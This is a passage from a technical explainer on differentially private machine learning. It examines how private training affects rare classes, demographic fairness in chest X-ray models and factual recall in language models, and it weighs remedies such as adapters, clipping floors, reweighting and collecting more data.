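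Their X-ray result is weak evidence about the effect of privacy. The network scored only 51% even at an ε of about 174,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the training procedure was probably failing. Three years later, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* reported 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8 on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, compared with 90.0% for the same pretrained network without privacy. It used a network designed to work without batch normalisation, much larger batches and carefully tuned noise.

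The researchers also checked whether this better training reduced the disparities. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 X-rays, they divided patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and measured how far each group's AUC fell below the overall figure. Over 20 training runs at ε = 8, the gaps were on average about the same for private and ordinary models. Individual small groups varied more, in both directions. They found the same at smaller ε and with models trained from scratch on datasets from earlier fairness studies.

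This is good evidence that private training doesn't always widen demographic gaps. It applies less well to rare classes, because patients in a small demographic group have mostly the same diseases as everyone else. A network can learn what pneumonia looks like from the majority and recognise it in the minority, but it can't learn a rare disease that way. The researchers warn that groups may need to reach some minimum size before private models perform as well on them as ordinary models do.

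De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the extra disparity mostly comes from reusing settings tuned for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including income records and photos of faces, mostly at ε = 5. For the smaller datasets, they tried 384 combinations of settings. Tuning for private training often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the disparity.

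Differences in training and in the measure of performance help explain why these findings seem to conflict. Demelius and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with batches of 256 or 512, so their tuning could not show the benefits of pretraining or very large batches. On the income data, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in AUC. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction, which can suit one group better than another. The X-ray comparison used AUC, so it doesn't rule out wider gaps in the decisions a hospital would make with a fixed cut-off.

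### Facts that appear only a few times

The same problem occurs in language models with rare facts, and a model that hasn't learned a fact may invent one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained. Each sequence of 512 tokens counted as one record.

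The researchers then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. An automated scorer, FactScore, broke the text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| On other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| On all the articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
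| On all the articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| On all the articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

The first row is the fairest baseline because that model had learned Wikipedia's style but had not been trained on the new articles. On AI topics, ordinary training on those articles added 7.4 points over this baseline. Private training added 3.5 points at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. GPT-J without fine-tuning scored 32.9%, slightly above the private model at ε = 8.

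The private models' errors could be far from the truth. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, the model trained at ε = 16 described a first-person shooter game. The ordinary model was also wrong, but it was closer, describing a scientific tool for generating molecular structures. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong continuations more likely. On a given topic, private models often had better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, but got fewer facts right. Private fine-tuning had little effect on facts that GPT-J had already learned.

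These differences are small and depend on the scorer. On science topics, the private model at ε = 8 scored about 2.6 points below the ordinary one on the main scorer. With a different language model as the judge, the gap was 1.7 points, and it disappeared when the models generated text with more randomness. Agreement between the main scorer and human annotators was also weak, especially for text from the private model.

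Even so, human ratings also favoured the ordinary model. Graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the half with higher automated scores, the real article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. The gap was smaller when the students judged for themselves whether the claims were true, with 51% rated true against 43%.

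Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on *VaultGemma*. The third column covers randomly chosen older articles.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2) | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

Two other ordinary Gemma models, each with about two billion weights, also beat VaultGemma in every column. On science, GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, even though GPT-2 dates from 2019, before any of these articles existed, and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 used newer training methods, and Gemma 2, which shared VaultGemma's training data, was twice VaultGemma's size.

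### How often must a fact appear?

Ramesh and colleagues invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, so that they could control exactly how often each one appeared in the training data. They trained GPT-2 on these facts for 15 epochs, or passes over the data, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per epoch. They counted a group of facts as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

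Without privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or about 900 times over the whole run. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives two different thresholds, 30 appearances per epoch and 7. The lower figure fits its conclusion that pretraining helps, because a GPT-2 trained from scratch needed 30 at that ε.

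These thresholds shouldn't be applied to larger training runs. The copies total only 580 records, and the researchers used batches of 64. At ε = 6, with σ = 1, the noise-batch ratio was 1/64, about 13,000 times VaultGemma's. The guarantee also allowed much more learning than occurred. Each copy of a fact was a separate record, so a fact with 60 copies had almost no protection as a group. The experiment shows that a model trained privately on a small dataset can fail to learn even facts that appear often, but it doesn't show how often a fact must appear among billions of records.

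### Remedies that cost little privacy

Training fewer weights improves accuracy when examples are scarce, without weakening the privacy guarantee. With 50 CIFAR-10 photos per class at ε = 1, Tobaben and colleagues' ResNet reached 54% accuracy when they trained every weight, 69% when they trained only the final layer and 68% with adapters. Adapters work better if the private data are unlike the pretraining data, because a new final layer can't correct unsuitable features.

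They also tested adapters on FLAIR, a collection of users' photos in which many labels are rare. Each user's photos counted as one record, and ε was 2. For a small network, adapters raised average precision, with every label counting equally, from 44.3% to 51.9%. A larger network reached 59%, compared with 75% without privacy. Xu and Chen report a related gain from freezing parts of a network in stages during training.

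Another option is to stop the clipping norm from becoming too small. As the network masters the common examples, adaptive clipping lowers C, which limits the influence of the examples it still gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues add a floor, $C_{\min}$:

$$C\leftarrow\max\big(C_{\min},\;C\cdot\exp(0.2\,(\tilde b-0.5))\big),$$

where $\tilde b$ is a noisy estimate of the share of gradients longer than 2.5C. On Fashion MNIST and on MNIST with few 8s, this improved accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without a floor, 7 over automatic clipping and 5 over a well-tuned constant C.

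The floor itself reveals nothing about the data, but estimating $\tilde b$ does. Zhao and colleagues add ten times as much noise to the count as to the gradients, so keeping the total ε unchanged requires only about 0.5% more noise on the gradients. The larger drawback is that the floor is another setting to tune, although a floor of 0.1 worked nearly as well as a tuned one in all their tests. When they included the privacy loss from tuning, the method still did well at moderate and large ε, but its advantage was inconsistent at small ε.

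Their results also qualify the earlier advice that a small C is harmless if the learning rate rises to match. That advice was based on overall accuracy, which can stay high while accuracy on the worst class falls.

Esipova and colleagues' method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks all gradients by the same factor, which is meant to preserve the direction of their average. In the worked step from the second section, the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2) would all shrink to a fifth of their length. Their sum would be (0.66, 0.48), which points in the same direction as the true average, whereas ordinary clipping turned it by 24 degrees. But one very long gradient could require shrinking all the others until the noise obscured them, so the method adjusts its threshold during training and clips the outliers. This also requires a noisy count, which weakens the privacy guarantee by a similarly small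 amount. Demelius and colleagues found that the method's benefits depended heavily on the other settings, and Zhao and colleagues found that its threshold, too, could shrink far enough to harm difficult classes.

### Reweighting and collecting more data

Ordinary training often handles a small class by giving its examples more weight or sampling them more often. In private training, a higher weight before clipping does nothing for an example whose gradient norm already exceeds C. A higher weight after clipping does increase the example's influence, but the example can then move the model further than the noise was calibrated to hide. For that example, doubling the weight is equivalent to halving σ, which would raise its ε from 0.95 to about 2.1 in the run from the accounting section. Quadrupling the weight would raise ε to about 6, and sampling the example twice as often instead would raise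 it to about 2.

A developer can keep the original guarantee by adding noise for everyone, which reduces accuracy on the other classes. Setting a separate clipping norm for each group involves the same choice. Developers can also add fairness penalties to the loss, but these methods require knowing each training record's group, which may itself be sensitive.

Weaker protection is especially risky for small groups because models tend to memorise their records more. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested this with coloured MNIST digits, in which three-quarters of the even digits were red and three-quarters of the odd ones blue. An audit with a canary in a minority colour gave a lower bound on ε of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a canary in a majority colour. The paper also tested a defence that removes easily memorised records before training. The defence removed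 more of the minority's records and reduced accuracy on that group further.

Collecting more examples of the small class avoids this trade-off. If the noise and sampling rate stay the same, doubling the number of examples doubles the class's signal-to-noise ratio without weakening anyone's guarantee. The difficulty is finding them. Based on multipliers from Tobaben and colleagues, a hospital that could train an ordinary classifier on ten scans of a rare disease might need 200 to 350 scans to train a private one at ε = 1. Adding scans of common diseases would help much less, and duplicating the ten scans it already has would weaken those patients' protection.
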